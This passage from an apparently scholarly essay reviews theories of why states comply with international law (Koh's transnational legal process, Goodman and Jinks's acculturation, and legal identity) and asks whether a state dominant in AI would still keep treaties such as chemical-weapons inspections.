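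Koh has since tried to close this gap by arguing, in his January 2025 essay *National Security Resilience and Reform*, that leaving an agreement should take as much participation by Congress as joining it did. Congress has already barred the president by law from leaving NATO without its permission. For most other agreements, it remains unsettled whether the president can leave without Congress, because the Supreme Court declined to decide the question in 1979, when President Carter ended a defence treaty, and Congress has seldom contested a withdrawal since. Koh's proposal would make leaving harder for an AI-dominant state that had adopted it in advance, but only if the state's legislature wanted to stay.

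### Does Koh explain the habit?

When President Obama nominated Koh as legal adviser to the State Department in 2009, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, criticised Koh's theory in *The Case Against Koh*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Posner (2009) accepts that international rules enter American law through treaties, statutes and court decisions. He disputes the theory's next step, in which officials get so used to complying that they do so even where a breach would serve the state better. In Koh's theory, he writes, this happens "by a process that Koh does not explain".

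That criticism is too harsh, because legal advisers, standard procedures and linked policies are an explanation of sorts, and the Haitian boat is an example of it. But Koh does not say how strong the habit becomes, or how much a leader would have to stand to gain before overriding it. A reader needs to know both to judge whether compliance would survive AI dominance.

Gregory Shaffer, another American law professor, argues in *Transnational Legal Process and State Change* (2012) that outside rules change a state more when they are clear, are widely accepted as legitimate, and suit its domestic elites and institutions. The balance of power between the state and those promoting the rules also matters. Shaffer was not writing about AI, but his conditions imply that outsiders would have little success in changing an AI-dominant state unless influential people at home already wanted the change.

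Posner also complains that Koh argues by example and chooses examples in which liberal causes win. Koh says, for instance, that an International Court of Justice ruling on the mining of Nicaragua's harbours turned public opinion and forced Reagan to retreat. Posner calls this account "largely baloney". He also cites the European Court of Justice, which kept an international rule out in 2008 when it refused to let a UN Security Council resolution on terrorist financing bind European states, because the resolution conflicted with European standards of fair procedure. Koh has replied to such critics that his theory does not require courts to count how many countries hold a view and follow the majority. Posner takes that as permission to ignore whatever rules Koh dislikes.

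The complaint about Koh's examples has some merit. Koh and his students sued to stop the government from returning Haitians caught on the high seas, and in 1993 the Supreme Court ruled against them. The policy changed the following year, after black members of Congress and their allies had campaigned against it. Koh uses this case to illustrate his theory, but the most authoritative interpretation of the law had favoured the government, and ordinary politics may explain the change just as well. He also often cites the Obama administration's announcement in 2011 that it would observe certain protections for wartime detainees out of a sense of legal obligation. The administration had already found that its policy matched those protections, so the promise required little change.

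Posner was writing a polemic about a nominee and gives no count of cases either. To learn how often Koh's process works, someone would have to collect every serious attempt by a government to escape a treaty, including the successful ones. Koh never claimed a high success rate. He said in 1999 that the process worked only "sporadically" and that its failures, such as Bosnia and Rwanda, were often easier to see.

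### The first Trump administration and after

The election of Donald Trump, who openly disdained international law, tested Koh's theory. Koh responded with a book, *The Trump Administration and International Law*, and *International Law vs. Donald Trump* (Koh, 2018), a reply to early critics, summarises its argument. Opponents outside government used an "outside strategy". When Trump barred travellers from several mostly Muslim countries a week into his term, they sued, and judges blocked the order. Civil servants used an "inside strategy", following international rules that their agencies had already absorbed, despite political pressure to drop them.

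Koh thought the combined result was that the United States kept "resigning without leaving". Trump would announce he was quitting an agreement, but legal, political and practical obstacles kept the country in as a half-hearted member. The Paris climate agreement was one of Koh's main examples. Its terms prevented any member from leaving quickly, and American states, cities and companies kept cutting emissions and told foreign governments that the president did not speak for everyone. Koh considered this situation bad but fixable, since a later government could resume full participation.

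Events partly supported Koh's argument. The American exit from the Paris agreement took effect only in November 2020, and the next president rejoined within months. But Trump left the Iran nuclear deal, Koh's other main example, two months after Koh's reply appeared, and in June 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a later version of the travel ban. The Paris agreement had a slow exit procedure and the Iran deal did not, which suggests that the wording of an agreement may matter as much as the habits of officials.

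Several critics thought Koh too hopeful, and he conceded much of their criticism. William Dodge warned that suing a government can backfire, because its lawyers then have to defend the disputed conduct and may commit the state to a worse reading of the law. Koh answered that litigants should choose their cases carefully. Frederic Sourgens feared an "ungluing", in which a president's sustained contempt for international law wears down the officials and agencies that maintain the habit of obeying it. He added that lawlessness might spread between countries through the same channels as compliance. Koh called these dangers real but hoped the fears were premature. He also said he was urging lawyers to make sure that other institutions stopped Trump, not predicting that they inevitably would.

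This last answer makes the theory more modest and harder to test. If the outcome depends on how hard lawyers fight, the theory's supporters can count a success as evidence for it and blame a failure on lawyers who didn't fight hard enough. In *Why Should We Care About International Law?* (2020), a review of the book, the international lawyer Monica Hakimi adds that the law influences conduct in diffuse ways that measures of obedience cannot fully capture. She also doubts that its worth lies mainly in the results it produces. She values it because it gives people in different countries a shared way to argue about how states use power. This is a good reason to regret the loss of international law, but it gives little reason to expect a dominant state to keep it, since that state's leaders might no longer feel any need to answer foreign arguments.

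The second Trump administration put more strain on the theory. Shortly before it began, Koh wrote that the rule of law "bends more easily than it breaks", and he expected lawsuits, leaks, foreign resistance and divisions among Trump's supporters to slow the president down. *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law* (2025), a survey edited by Jacob Katz Cogan, records that the term opened with withdrawals from international agreements and institutions and with breaches of American legal obligations. By May, in *One Hundred Days of Lawlessness* (2025), Koh was asking how robust the constitutional guardrails were. He has since written that unilateral presidential action has reached "crisis proportions". An analysis published by the Washington International Trade Association credits the internal resistance Koh described with blunting several of Trump's first-term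 policies, but describes Trump as overcoming it in his second term.

Koh blames a long growth in presidential power that began well before Trump. This fits his theory, since internalized rules need institutions to uphold them. It also means a state can lose this source of compliance while other states still have many ways to punish it. The contrast between Trump's two terms is the best available evidence of how strong the habit of compliance is, and it suggests that a determined leader can overcome that habit on a second attempt.

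### What the process needs from other states

This paragraph is inference from Koh's stages. Interaction can start without foreign leverage, since the Haitian and travel-ban lawsuits and the Senate's fight over the ABM Treaty all began at home. But someone must have both a reason and a right to complain. Refugees can often find a lawyer and a court, but a state that wants its inspectors admitted to a chemical plant has no such route. If the host government refuses, the inspecting state must hope that legislators or former officials take up its cause. Foreign governments could still raise the matter, but they would have no means of making an AI-dominant state respond.

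International bodies and domestic institutions can both interpret international law. An AI-dominant state could ignore an international court with few consequences, so interpretation by domestic courts would matter most. Their rulings would depend on who the judges are. Koh described the US Supreme Court in 2006 as split between "transnationalists", who wanted judges to bring international law into American law, and "nationalists", who thought that only Congress and the president should do so and who gave the president wide freedom in foreign affairs. A president who finds transnationalist judges inconvenient can appoint more nationalists.

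Once complete, internalization depends the least on other states, although the resulting law may let the leader avoid some obligations. The 1998 statute that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law allows the president to refuse an inspection that he considers a threat to national security. Internalization would also be difficult to sustain where courts and civil servants have no independence. Koh objects to the idea that only liberal democracies take part in the process, and he notes that even Libya under its dictatorship respected the international rules on letters of credit, which banks use to guarantee payment for traded goods. But a government that broke those rules would soon have trouble buying anything abroad, so Libya may have complied because of external leverage.

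A state that breaches international law meets friction at home and abroad. In an AI-dominant state, courts, whistleblowers and rival politicians could still obstruct the leader. Koh also relies on foreign retaliation, lost influence, and ministers who want their counterparts abroad to listen to them, but AI dominance would weaken most of these. Established rules with domestic defenders would therefore have the best chance of lasting. A treaty that the state joined only after it became dominant would lack both an old routine of compliance and the outside pressure to create one.

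## Goodman and Jinks on acculturation

Governments sometimes adopt a rule mainly because the governments around them have adopted it. The human rights law scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks call this *acculturation*. It doesn't require lawsuits or threats, so an AI-dominant state could in principle keep adopting new rules this way. But acculturation works through a state's ties to other states, and a state far more powerful than the rest may stop caring what they think.

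### Three ways to influence a state

In *How to Influence States*, Goodman and Jinks (2004) describe three mechanisms that can change a state's behaviour. *Coercion* changes the costs and benefits of conforming, by punishing states that do not conform or rewarding those that do. In *Socializing States* (2013), they call this *material inducement*, which fits better because it also covers rewards. In *persuasion*, officials examine the case for a norm and accept the norm because it fits what they already believe and value. In *acculturation*, officials take on the beliefs and habits of the surrounding culture without weighing the norm's merits or the material gains from following it.

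A government that has always kept foreigners out of its chemical plants might join the Chemical Weapons Convention and let inspectors in for several reasons. It may want to avoid the convention's restrictions on trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. Its officials may have studied the inspection system and concluded that it makes weapons programmes harder to hide. Or they may have noticed that nearly every state they respect already belongs, and felt uneasy about being among the few that don't. An observer would see the same behaviour in each case.

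A state's motive for admitting inspectors would matter once circumstances changed. The three motives roughly match those that Kelman separated in his experiments. Material inducement resembles what he called compliance, persuasion resembles internalization, and acculturation resembles identification, which lasts as long as the relationship behind it. If that parallel holds, an acculturated state would keep admitting inspectors as long as it wanted to resemble the states that admit them.

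### How the pressure works

Acculturation includes several processes. One is mimicry, where a government copies what seems to be normal practice. In *International Law and State Socialization*, Goodman and Jinks (2005) describe global "scripts" for what a liberal or modern state does, which officials often follow without asking why. Governments also seek status, and they identify with other states and want to be like them. Officials may also feel uncomfortable standing apart from the group, or saying one thing in public while believing another.

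Goodman and Jinks sort these pressures into two kinds. Social pressures come from other people, who can praise, shame or exclude. Cognitive pressures come from within, as when an official feels uneasy about acting out of role. Goodman and Jinks deny that this makes officials unthinking. Officials have a motive to conform, but they do not calculate precisely what they stand to gain or lose, and under some conditions they simply gather as much approval and peace of mind as they can.

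A persuaded government responds to the content of a norm, while an acculturated one responds to its relationship with a *reference group*, the states whose approval it seeks and whose behaviour it copies. Goodman and Jinks expect more conformity when the group matters more to the state, when the state has more contact with it, and when the group is larger.

Michał Balcerzak (2014), in a review of *Socializing States*, offers the Council of Europe as an example. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has doubled its membership since 1989, largely because former communist countries wanted to be "in the same club" as Western Europe. Balcerzak thinks material inducement was not decisive, and that most of the new members improved their human rights records under the pressures of membership. He may be underrating the inducements, since many of these governments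 also hoped to join the European Union, which offered a large market and subsidies. Russia is a less encouraging case, because it shows that a large state can give up membership after a quarter of a century for something it wants more. It joined in 1996, amid doubts about whether it was ready, and the Council expelled it in 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Goodman and Jinks say little about which states resist this kind of pressure. Koh raised the examples of the United States, China and North Korea in his reply to their article. Goodman and Jinks agreed that a state's position in international society affects how likely it is to respond, but they did not say how.

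Their three conditions allow a rough inference about an AI-dominant state. The group of other states would be as large as before. Contact with them might fall if the state needed less trade and fewer allies. The group's importance is the hardest to predict, because it depends on whom the state's leaders compare themselves with.

Goodman and Jinks accept that states as such are never socialized, only the individuals who act for them. Those individuals include more than leaders, and a state without peers would still employ judges, diplomats and scientists who had peers abroad. A government lawyer who had defended a clumsy breach of international law might dread a conference of foreign colleagues, even if the president would not notice their disapproval.

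### Adopting the form without the practice

Goodman and Jinks associate acculturation with *incomplete internalization*, in which a state conforms in public without accepting the norm in private. A government that only wants to look like its neighbours can often do so through visible steps, such as signing a treaty, creating a ministry or adding a clause to its constitution. It may then carry on as before wherever it thinks nobody is looking. Sociologists call this gap between formal commitment and practice *decoupling*.

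Koh took this to mean that acculturation was a halfway stage between coercion and persuasion, but Goodman and Jinks disagreed. They define acculturation by how it happens, not by how fully the norm is accepted, and they think it can end in unconditional acceptance, as when officials take a norm so much for granted that no alternative occurs to them. They emphasise the incomplete cases, in which a state changes its laws but not its practice, because those are the easiest to identify as acculturation. A state that had been persuaded would presumably have changed both.

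Decoupling raises an obvious worry, which Goodman and Jinks (2008), in *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, put as the question of whether acculturation institutionalizes non-compliance. Their earlier reply to critics had described three ways in which an empty promise can acquire substance:

- **New openings at home.** Once a government has ratified a treaty, campaigners gain legitimacy and citizens have something to cite when they complain. This can happen even if the government never meant to change anything.
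- **The "civilizing force of hypocrisy".** The phrase comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. Audiences expect a government to live up to what it has said in public and press it when it doesn't. Officials may also bring their beliefs into line with their speeches, because the mismatch is unpleasant.
- **Learning by other states.** If ratification turns out to mean little, other states stop giving credit for it. The next government that wants their approval has to pass a law, and eventually it may have to show a good record.

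Goodman and Jinks did not consider AI dominance, but it would affect these mechanisms differently. The openings at home depend on domestic institutions, much as Koh's process does, so they could remain even if other states were weak. Hypocrisy would still have some force if voters and officials remembered what the government had promised. The learning process looks more fragile because it relies on other states being willing to withhold approval, and states that depended on the dominant state might keep praising it for empty gestures. The dominant state might also be unusually good at such gestures, since with enough AI it could file perfect reports on every treaty and perhaps hide what they left out.

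### The evidence from worldwide imitation

Most of the evidence for acculturation is that very different countries have ended up with similar institutions. Goodman and Jinks imagine someone studying how a hundred states wrote their recent constitutions. The politicians and quarrels would differ from state to state, but the constitutions are strikingly alike and becoming more so. Goodman and Jinks see similar patterns in education, environmental protection, human rights and the military, and argue that neither coercion nor persuasion adequately explains them.

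Human rights treaties show both how states imitate each other and how their commitments can differ from their conduct. Guatemala ratified its first global treaty against discrimination towards women in 1982, when its government was reportedly imprisoning and killing people for their political views. By 1992 it had ratified all six main human rights treaties.

Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui tested the pattern more widely in a 2005 study of government repression between 1976 and 1999. They compared each country's level of repression with how many of the six treaties it had ratified and how closely it was tied to international campaigning organisations. Ratification alone did not reduce repression, and sometimes repression got worse. But countries with closer ties to these organisations tended to improve. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that even insincere ratifications had helped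 to build a worldwide movement that changed conduct. Goodman and Jinks had reservations about how the study estimated abuses but thought its findings fitted their account. The results are correlations, and countries with close ties to campaigning organisations may have been easier to reform anyway.

Decoupling is also weaker evidence for acculturation than it appears. It counts against persuasion but not against material inducement. A government that signs a treaty to please an aid donor, then ignores it because the donor never checks, will show the same gap between commitment and practice. To rule out inducement, we would need to see norms spreading without powerful states backing them.

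Goodman and Jinks offer women's suffrage, decolonisation, and economic and social rights as such cases. These spread in the same general pattern as norms that suited powerful states, which suggests to them that acculturation does not depend on the relative strength of the states involved. Women's suffrage is a good example, since no great power was punishing countries for keeping women from voting. Decolonisation is a more doubtful one, because the United States and the Soviet Union both pressed European empires to give up colonies at times, and colonial wars were expensive.

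Goodman and Jinks add that powerful states are often late to adopt human rights law, which they read as a sign that weak states can influence strong ones. Late adoption also suggests that strong states feel less pressure to conform, as does the long American delay in ratifying the Genocide Convention.

### Britain and the Genocide Convention

In *Do States Socialize?* (2005), José Alvarez, then a law professor at Columbia, tested the theory against one case, Britain's path to joining the Genocide Convention. He drew on the historian Brian Simpson, who had traced that path through newly opened British archives. Britain had just helped to defeat a genocidal regime and had no wish to keep the option of genocide open, but it nearly voted against the draft in 1948 and did not ratify until 1970.

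The archives contain a good deal of support for Goodman and Jinks. British officials doubted that the Genocide Convention was useful, since genocide was already a crime, but no other government was so dismissive and their position became embarrassing. In December 1948 the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary that failing to vote in favour would put Britain in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa, and Britain voted in favour. Later, supporters of ratification argued that the country's prestige required it and that staying out invited charges of antisemitism.

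But Simpson also found much that the theory leaves out. The Home Office worried about having to hand over people wanted on political charges, and it knew how to delay. A Jewish member of Parliament kept pressing the matter. Government lawyers raised one problem after another, and the doubters prevailed until a new Labour government overruled them. Alvarez complains that Goodman and Jinks have produced "pop psychology without people". He also suspects that officials usually do weigh the pros and cons, at least in legalistic countries and on matters that aren't routine. If they did so over a largely symbolic treaty, he thinks they would be even more likely to do so before committing to retrain the police or reform the prisons.

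Goodman and Jinks agree that case studies are needed but interpret this one differently. They quote Simpson's remark that avoiding embarrassment was "always a powerful motive in British diplomacy", and argue that Britain disliked being an outlier and that the officials who worried about status were not assessing the merits of the ban on genocide. They also warn against generalising from Britain, which was rich, militarily strong and deeply committed to the rule of law.

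The documents they quote give more mixed evidence than their conclusion suggests. Shawcross told the foreign secretary that he thought the criticism would be justified, which suggests he had been partly persuaded. A joint memorandum of 1952 warned that staying out would give the Communists useful propaganda, which is a calculation about a rival. Concern for status clearly influenced British officials, but seldom on its own.

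Two details of Britain's case are relevant to powerful states. First, Britain already accepted the ban on genocide, so embarrassment achieved at most a vote and, after two decades, a ratification that required little of Britain. Second, opponents of joining could point out that the United States had not joined either. A powerful state that stays outside a treaty weakens the pressure on all other states to join, including those that might otherwise have pressed it to do so. If an AI-dominant state left a treaty, others might follow, leaving fewer members to put pressure on it.

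Alvarez also worried about how long acculturation takes, since a policy maker who wants a government to stop torturing people now will take little comfort from success in twenty years. Goodman and Jinks replied that another twenty to forty years might be a reasonable time to build a lasting human rights culture, and that women's suffrage and decolonisation had at times spread quickly. They argued that acculturation is slow but durable, whereas coercion and persuasion have trouble sustaining a change without it. This durability would help an AI-dominant state keep rules it had absorbed earlier, but it would do much less for new rules, such as those for advanced AI itself, which would have had little time to become normal.

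Alvarez also pointed out that the global scripts increasingly reflected Western priorities, so a theory that praised conformity might look like a defence of American soft power. Goodman and Jinks replied that some norms had spread against the wishes of the powerful. His objection also suggests that an AI-dominant state might write the scripts itself. It would then feel no pressure to conform to a reference group, because the group would be copying it.

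### Is disapproval a sanction?

If disapproval is a penalty that other states impose for a breach, it is an external sanction, and acculturation relies on sanctions to make states keep the law. Goodman and Jinks come close to conceding this when they describe social pressure as working through "social/reputational costs". It differs from material inducement only in that the costs are not material. Kelman, too, classed behaviour aimed at winning approval as compliance.

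But disapproval can hurt a state in more than one way. It often signals material losses to come, because a government with a bad reputation finds it harder to borrow, trade or recruit allies. AI dominance would remove most of a state's reason to fear those losses. Disapproval can also hurt by itself, as it seems to have hurt the British diplomats of 1948. Other states could still hurt a dominant state this way, but only if its leaders cared about being disapproved of. The discomfort that officials feel when nobody criticises them is an internal sanction, and it is hard to separate from a self-image that doesn't depend on what others think.

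Exclusion is the harshest social penalty, and a very powerful state may be immune to it even without AI dominance. Alvarez notes that international bodies rarely expel or suspend a member unless their own rules allow it, with apartheid South Africa a notorious exception. Under the UN Charter, suspending or expelling a member requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. If one of them became AI-dominant, it could use its veto to keep its seat, whatever it did.

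Acculturation is therefore only partly a source of compliance without sanctions. The pressure a state feels internally to conform could persist after other states lose the power to punish it. Social pressure from other states is itself a sanction, though one that a dominant state cannot simply remove by force.

### A state without peers

The theory supports two opposite predictions about an AI-dominant state. Neither comes from Goodman and Jinks.

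On one view, an AI-dominant state would stop caring about approval because it would no longer have a reference group. People tend to compare themselves with those they see as similar. The leaders of a state with far better technology, medicine and weapons might see little resemblance between themselves and other governments, and would think of them as clients or petitioners. Psychologists have tested whether feeling powerful makes people less attentive to others, but they studied individuals, not governments. If this prediction is right, acculturation would fade as the state's lead grew, first for the rules it found most inconvenient.

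On the other view, the state would want approval more than ever, because approval would be one of the few things it still lacked. Force cannot make people sincerely admire a country, and praise given out of fear is worth little to a leader who knows the reason for it. Goodman and Jinks make the related point that acculturation resists abuse, because it depends on trust and legitimacy that abuse would destroy. A dominant state that wanted respect would then have a reason to keep at least the rules that other people valued.

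Even if the desire for status survives, this hopeful prediction has a weakness, because keeping treaties is only one way to be admired. A state that cured cancer or shared cheap energy might win so much goodwill that excluding a few inspectors would hardly hurt its standing. A state that keeps the law for status also has most reason to keep it where others can see, so we should expect the decoupling found in human rights law. The state would join the treaties and make generous speeches, but take less care over what happens inside its laboratories.

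Several observations could help distinguish the predictions. If the state had stopped caring, it would no longer explain itself. It would ignore or dismiss complaints, and it would come to treat visible and hidden rules much the same. A state that still sought status would go on denying, justifying and apologising, and it would keep conspicuous rules better than obscure ones. It should also follow the countries it admired, becoming more willing to drop a rule once they had.

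If a state gives way when a large trading partner complains, fear of losing business may explain it. If the state also gave way to a small country that could neither help nor harm it, that would be much better evidence that it cares about its standing. If it kept complying where nobody was watching, neither explanation would fit well, and its behavior would point to persuasion, routine or self-image.

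No existing case tests the two predictions cleanly, because every powerful state so far has had something to lose. Strong states joined human rights treaties late, but they did join, which fits both predictions. The landmine campaign of the 1990s is a better test. The United States had no military equal and faced little prospect of punishment, yet it met the campaigners partway, without signing the ban. It seems to have still cared about its standing, but only until winning approval required a sacrifice.

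## Legal identity as a reason to comply

On 2 August 1914 Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to agree to let the German army march through on its way to France. In return Germany offered to respect Belgian independence and pay for any damage. A treaty of 1839 had made Belgium permanently neutral, which obliged it to keep every foreign army out. The Belgian government knew its forces could not hold out but refused anyway, replying that acceptance would "sacrifice the honour of the nation".

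*Legal identity* is a state's view of itself as law-abiding, which is close to the older idea of honour. *International Obligations* (2009) distinguishes obligations that a state owes to another state with which it has made a bargain, to a rule it has chosen to follow, and to itself, as with a sense of honour. An obligation that a state owes to itself doesn't depend on other states, so having power over them doesn't cancel it. Legal identity therefore looks like the most promising source of compliance for a state that others cannot punish.

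Officials who comply because of their state's legal identity follow what the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen call a *logic of appropriateness*. They ask what someone in their position ought to do in a situation like this one, whereas officials following a *logic of consequences* compare what they would gain and lose from each option. An official following the logic of appropriateness admits the chemical inspectors because turning them away is not something her country does. Unlike the British diplomats who worried about their standing in 1948, she would feel the same even if no other government ever found out about a refusal.

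Belgium is an imperfect example because honour was not its leaders' only reason to refuse, though it may have been the decisive one. They also hoped for British and French help, and had good reason to doubt that Germany would leave after the war.

### Three accounts of a law-abiding state

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, gave the liberal account in a 1995 article, *International Law in a World of Liberal States*. By liberal states she meant those with representative government, a market economy and protected civil and political rights. On her account, officials in such states are used to losing in court and obeying the judgment. They carry the habit abroad, where their courts and regulators increasingly deal directly with foreign counterparts. If that is right, the habit comes from domestic legal practice, and a lead in AI would not by itself remove it. But Slaughter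 developed the argument by imagining a world made up only of liberal states, so it offers less reassurance about how a liberal AI-dominant state would treat an authoritarian rival.

Koh objected in 1997 that a liberal identity is neither permanent nor necessary for compliance. South Africa, Poland, Argentina and Chile had all changed regime types. Illiberal states also keep much of international law, especially in commerce, as his Libyan example was meant to show. For a dominant state, the point about permanence matters more. A country could be liberal when it gained its lead and become illiberal later, perhaps because a small group had used the AI behind that lead to take control of the government.

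Koh also asked whether keeping the law might help make a state law-abiding. Constructivists, who hold that states form their identities and interests partly by dealing with one another, would say that it does. When a government keeps its treaties and defends its conduct in legal terms, others treat it as law-abiding, and its officials come to think of it that way. West Germany is a plausible case. Its 1949 constitution, which the occupying powers had to approve, gives the general rules of international law precedence over ordinary statutes and forbids preparing a war of aggression. Germany kept both provisions after it regained full sovereignty in 1991.

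If compliance builds a state's identity as law-abiding, each breach that its leaders get away with should weaken that identity a little. Silence from governments that depended on an AI-dominant state would speed this up. These are inferences, since the constructivists were not writing about dominance.

The third account uses the concept of *ontological security* from psychology and sociology, meaning a person's need for a stable sense of who they are. Jennifer Mitzen argued in 2006 that states also have this need and meet it through settled routines with other states. They can become attached even to a dangerous routine, such as a long rivalry, because their identity depends on it. Brent Steele, whose 2008 book uses Belgium as one of its cases, puts more weight on the story a state tells about itself and the shame its leaders feel when they act against it. Both expect states to accept material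 losses to protect their identity, as an AI-dominant state would have to do to comply with a treaty that conflicted with its material interests.

But ontological security can attach to any identity. A country that sees itself as law-abiding would protect that image by admitting the inspectors, while one that sees itself as the indispensable defender of freedom might feel threatened by them and send them home. In Mitzen's version, dominance would also upset the routines that supported the old identity, and nobody can predict what would replace them.

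### Who refused the United States?

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, began work in 2002. The United States had not joined and did not want the Court to try Americans, so it asked other governments, including many that had joined, to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the Court. American law required the administration to cut off military aid to members of the Court that did not sign, with exceptions for NATO members and certain other allies.

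Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, compared the states that signed with those that refused and examined the reasons governments gave for refusing. American power and the threat of losing military aid explained some of the signatures. But many of the governments that refused cited the Court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their commitment.

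Downs and his colleagues suspected that states mostly join treaties they would have kept anyway. Such a treaty *screens* out unwilling states but does not *constrain* those that join. In the case Kelley studied, the United States gave governments new reasons to back out after they had joined. Some still refused, so Kelley concludes that commitments both screen and constrain.

By May 2007, according to Cotton's count in the *African Human Rights Law Journal*, 100 governments had reportedly signed and 54 had publicly refused. Of 47 African countries outside North Africa, 37 had signed and only seven were still holding out. Those seven included South Africa, but also Niger, which scored poorly on the rule of law. Botswana, which scored well and belonged to the Court, had signed. A few African cases cannot overturn a worldwide pattern, but they show that a strong legal system at home was neither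 enough to make a government refuse nor always necessary.

Military aid also complicates the pattern. Many of the European countries that score highest on the rule of law were NATO members, so they lost no aid by refusing. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of the research, Simmons lists selection and endogeneity among the weaknesses of the whole field. Endogeneity is the problem that whatever leads a state to join a treaty may also lead it to comply.

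The governments that refused gave up aid to keep a promise that hardly anyone would have punished them for breaking, as the identity theories predict. But their behaviour may be weak evidence of how an AI-dominant state would act. Most of them were weak, and weak states have their own reasons to want a court that can restrain strong ones. The aid was also small compared with what a dominant state might gain by dropping an arms treaty.

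The United States, the country nearest to dominance in this case, was the one making the requests. It had powerful courts and a long legal tradition, and it used its strength to persuade other states to work around a treaty they had joined. It had never joined the treaty itself, so it broke no promise of its own. Its conduct is still hard to explain on the liberal account, which implies that a habit of law at home should have made the country more respectful of other states' legal commitments.

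### The politicians behind the state

In *Due Deference* (2017), Bayram studied individuals instead. She surveyed German politicians, using two experiments on whether to comply with international rules, and measured their *cosmopolitan social identity*, roughly how far they saw themselves as members of a world community. Politicians who scored high felt a legal obligation and preferred compliance for reasons other than self-interest. Those who scored low lacked this respect for the law and treated compliance strategically. A second experiment, on a *convenience sample* (people chosen because they were easy to recruit), gave similar results.

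The finding supports the idea that identity can produce a sense of obligation, but it complicates the claim that a state as a whole has a legal identity. Germany's constitution is unusually friendly to international law, yet German politicians differed in whether they felt bound by that law. If the same is true elsewhere, a dominant state's behaviour would depend heavily on who held office, and an election could change it even if the country's laws and traditions stayed the same.

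Bayram's measure also differs from what the identity theories require. The cosmopolitans in her study felt bound because they identified with people beyond Germany. A politician could instead feel bound out of national pride that Germans keep their word. A large lead in AI could easily make leaders feel less like members of a world community while leaving them just as proud of their own country's legal tradition.

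A survey also cannot show what politicians would do when the stakes were high. The burden of complying seems to matter even to people with a strong shared identity. Among German parliamentarians, both a European identity and the burden of complying helped predict support for obeying European Union law. Nobody has run such a study on the leaders of a state that others could not punish, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

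### Escaping the rule and keeping the self-image

A state that wants to think of itself as law-abiding needs only to believe that it is complying with the law, which can be easier than complying. The US agreements about the International Criminal Court show how this can work. Under Article 98(2) of the Rome Statute, the Court's founding treaty, the Court may not demand a person's surrender if this would force a state to break certain agreements with the country that sent that person. The United States had refused to join the treaty but relied on this clause to avoid the Court, arguing that its new agreements fell under it. *Protecting the Protectors* (Dietz 2004) sets out the American case, including the promise to investigate and prosecute US nationals. The European Union and the international lawyer James Crawford disputed the American reading of the clause.

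Bayram, in *Doubts on Doubts*, a blog post defending the importance of international law, points out that states need to justify their behaviour in legal terms. This constrains them, because some conduct is very hard to justify, but it is also why governments employ people to produce justifications. Senators defeated the Reagan administration's broad reading of the ABM Treaty, but it might have lasted if nobody at home had had the means or the motive to challenge it.

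A government can also admit that a rule exists and claim an exception. When NATO was preparing to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo without UN Security Council approval, the German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, told parliament that the decision must not become a precedent. Germany took part in the bombing in 1999 and still regarded itself as a firm supporter of international law. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had gone further in August 1914, when the German army had already crossed the Belgian border. He told the Reichstag that the invasion was contrary to international law, pleaded that "necessity knows no law", and promised to repair the wrong once Germany had reached its military goals. He evidently cared how the invasion looked in law, but this did not prevent it.

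The state can also leave a treaty, as the United States left the ABM Treaty. *Strong States' Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* cites American absence and withdrawal from multilateral agreements as a sign that treaties may be less effective than people often argue. A defender of the identity theories could reply that a state with no legal identity would not bother to give notice before leaving. That is a fair reply, but notice does not help the countries that wanted their inspectors admitted to the chemical plants.

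Legal identity should therefore protect some rules much better than others. Its protection would be strongest where the rule is precise enough that nobody can honestly misread it, such as the ban on using chemical weapons, and weaker for the duties around that ban. For instance, an AI-dominant state could decide that a new kind of automated laboratory does not count as a plant that inspectors may visit, and its officials might sincerely believe it.

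### How the United States and China describe themselves

The United States and China are the most likely candidates for AI dominance. Both claim in official documents to respect international law, but they leave themselves different ways to avoid complying with it.

The United States' description of itself as bound by international law starts with domestic law. The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", and the Supreme Court declared in 1900 that "international law is part of our law". But the same judgment allowed the government's own acts to override international custom, and Congress can override a treaty in American courts by passing a later statute. The treaty then still binds the United States internationally, even though American courts will not enforce it.

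A dispute with Mexico shows both the self-image and its limits. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell dozens of Mexicans on death row of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush accepted that his country had to comply and told state courts to review the cases. He also withdrew the United States from the protocol that had allowed the Court to hear the dispute. In 2008 the Supreme Court agreed that the ruling created an international obligation, but held that neither the ruling nor the president's order bound the courts of Texas. Texas executed one of the prisoners that August. Mexico had little power to punish the United States, so Bush's order is modest evidence that legal identity was a reason to comply, though he also had an interest in protecting Americans arrested abroad.

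In its official documents, the United States claims to follow the law on the use of force but reads it broadly. A White House report of December 2016 detailed the legal limits on American military operations. It also claimed a right to act in self-defence on the territory of a state "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat itself, a reading many governments do not accept. Strategy documents vary more with the administration. The Pentagon's 2005 defence strategy listed the use of international forums and judicial processes, alongside terrorism, as "a strategy of the weak". The 2022 National Security Strategy supported a rules-based order, and the 2025 one promised to stop international organisations from eroding American sovereignty.

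China's self-description starts with sovereignty. The preamble to its constitution commits it to mutual respect for territorial integrity and to non-interference, and opposes "hegemonism", the domination of other countries by a strong one. Its Law on Foreign Relations, in force since July 2023, supports an international order based on international law with the United Nations at its centre, and commits China to carrying out its treaties in good faith. Under the same law, treaties must not conflict with the constitution, and carrying them out must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. An official who wanted to refuse an inspection could cite that last condition without appearing to reject the treaty.

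In its response to the South China Sea arbitration, for example, China rejected the most authoritative ruling available while presenting itself as a defender of international law. In July 2016 a tribunal set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled largely in favour of the Philippines. China's foreign ministry called the award "null and void", argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and had itself damaged the convention, and said that China would continue to abide by international law.

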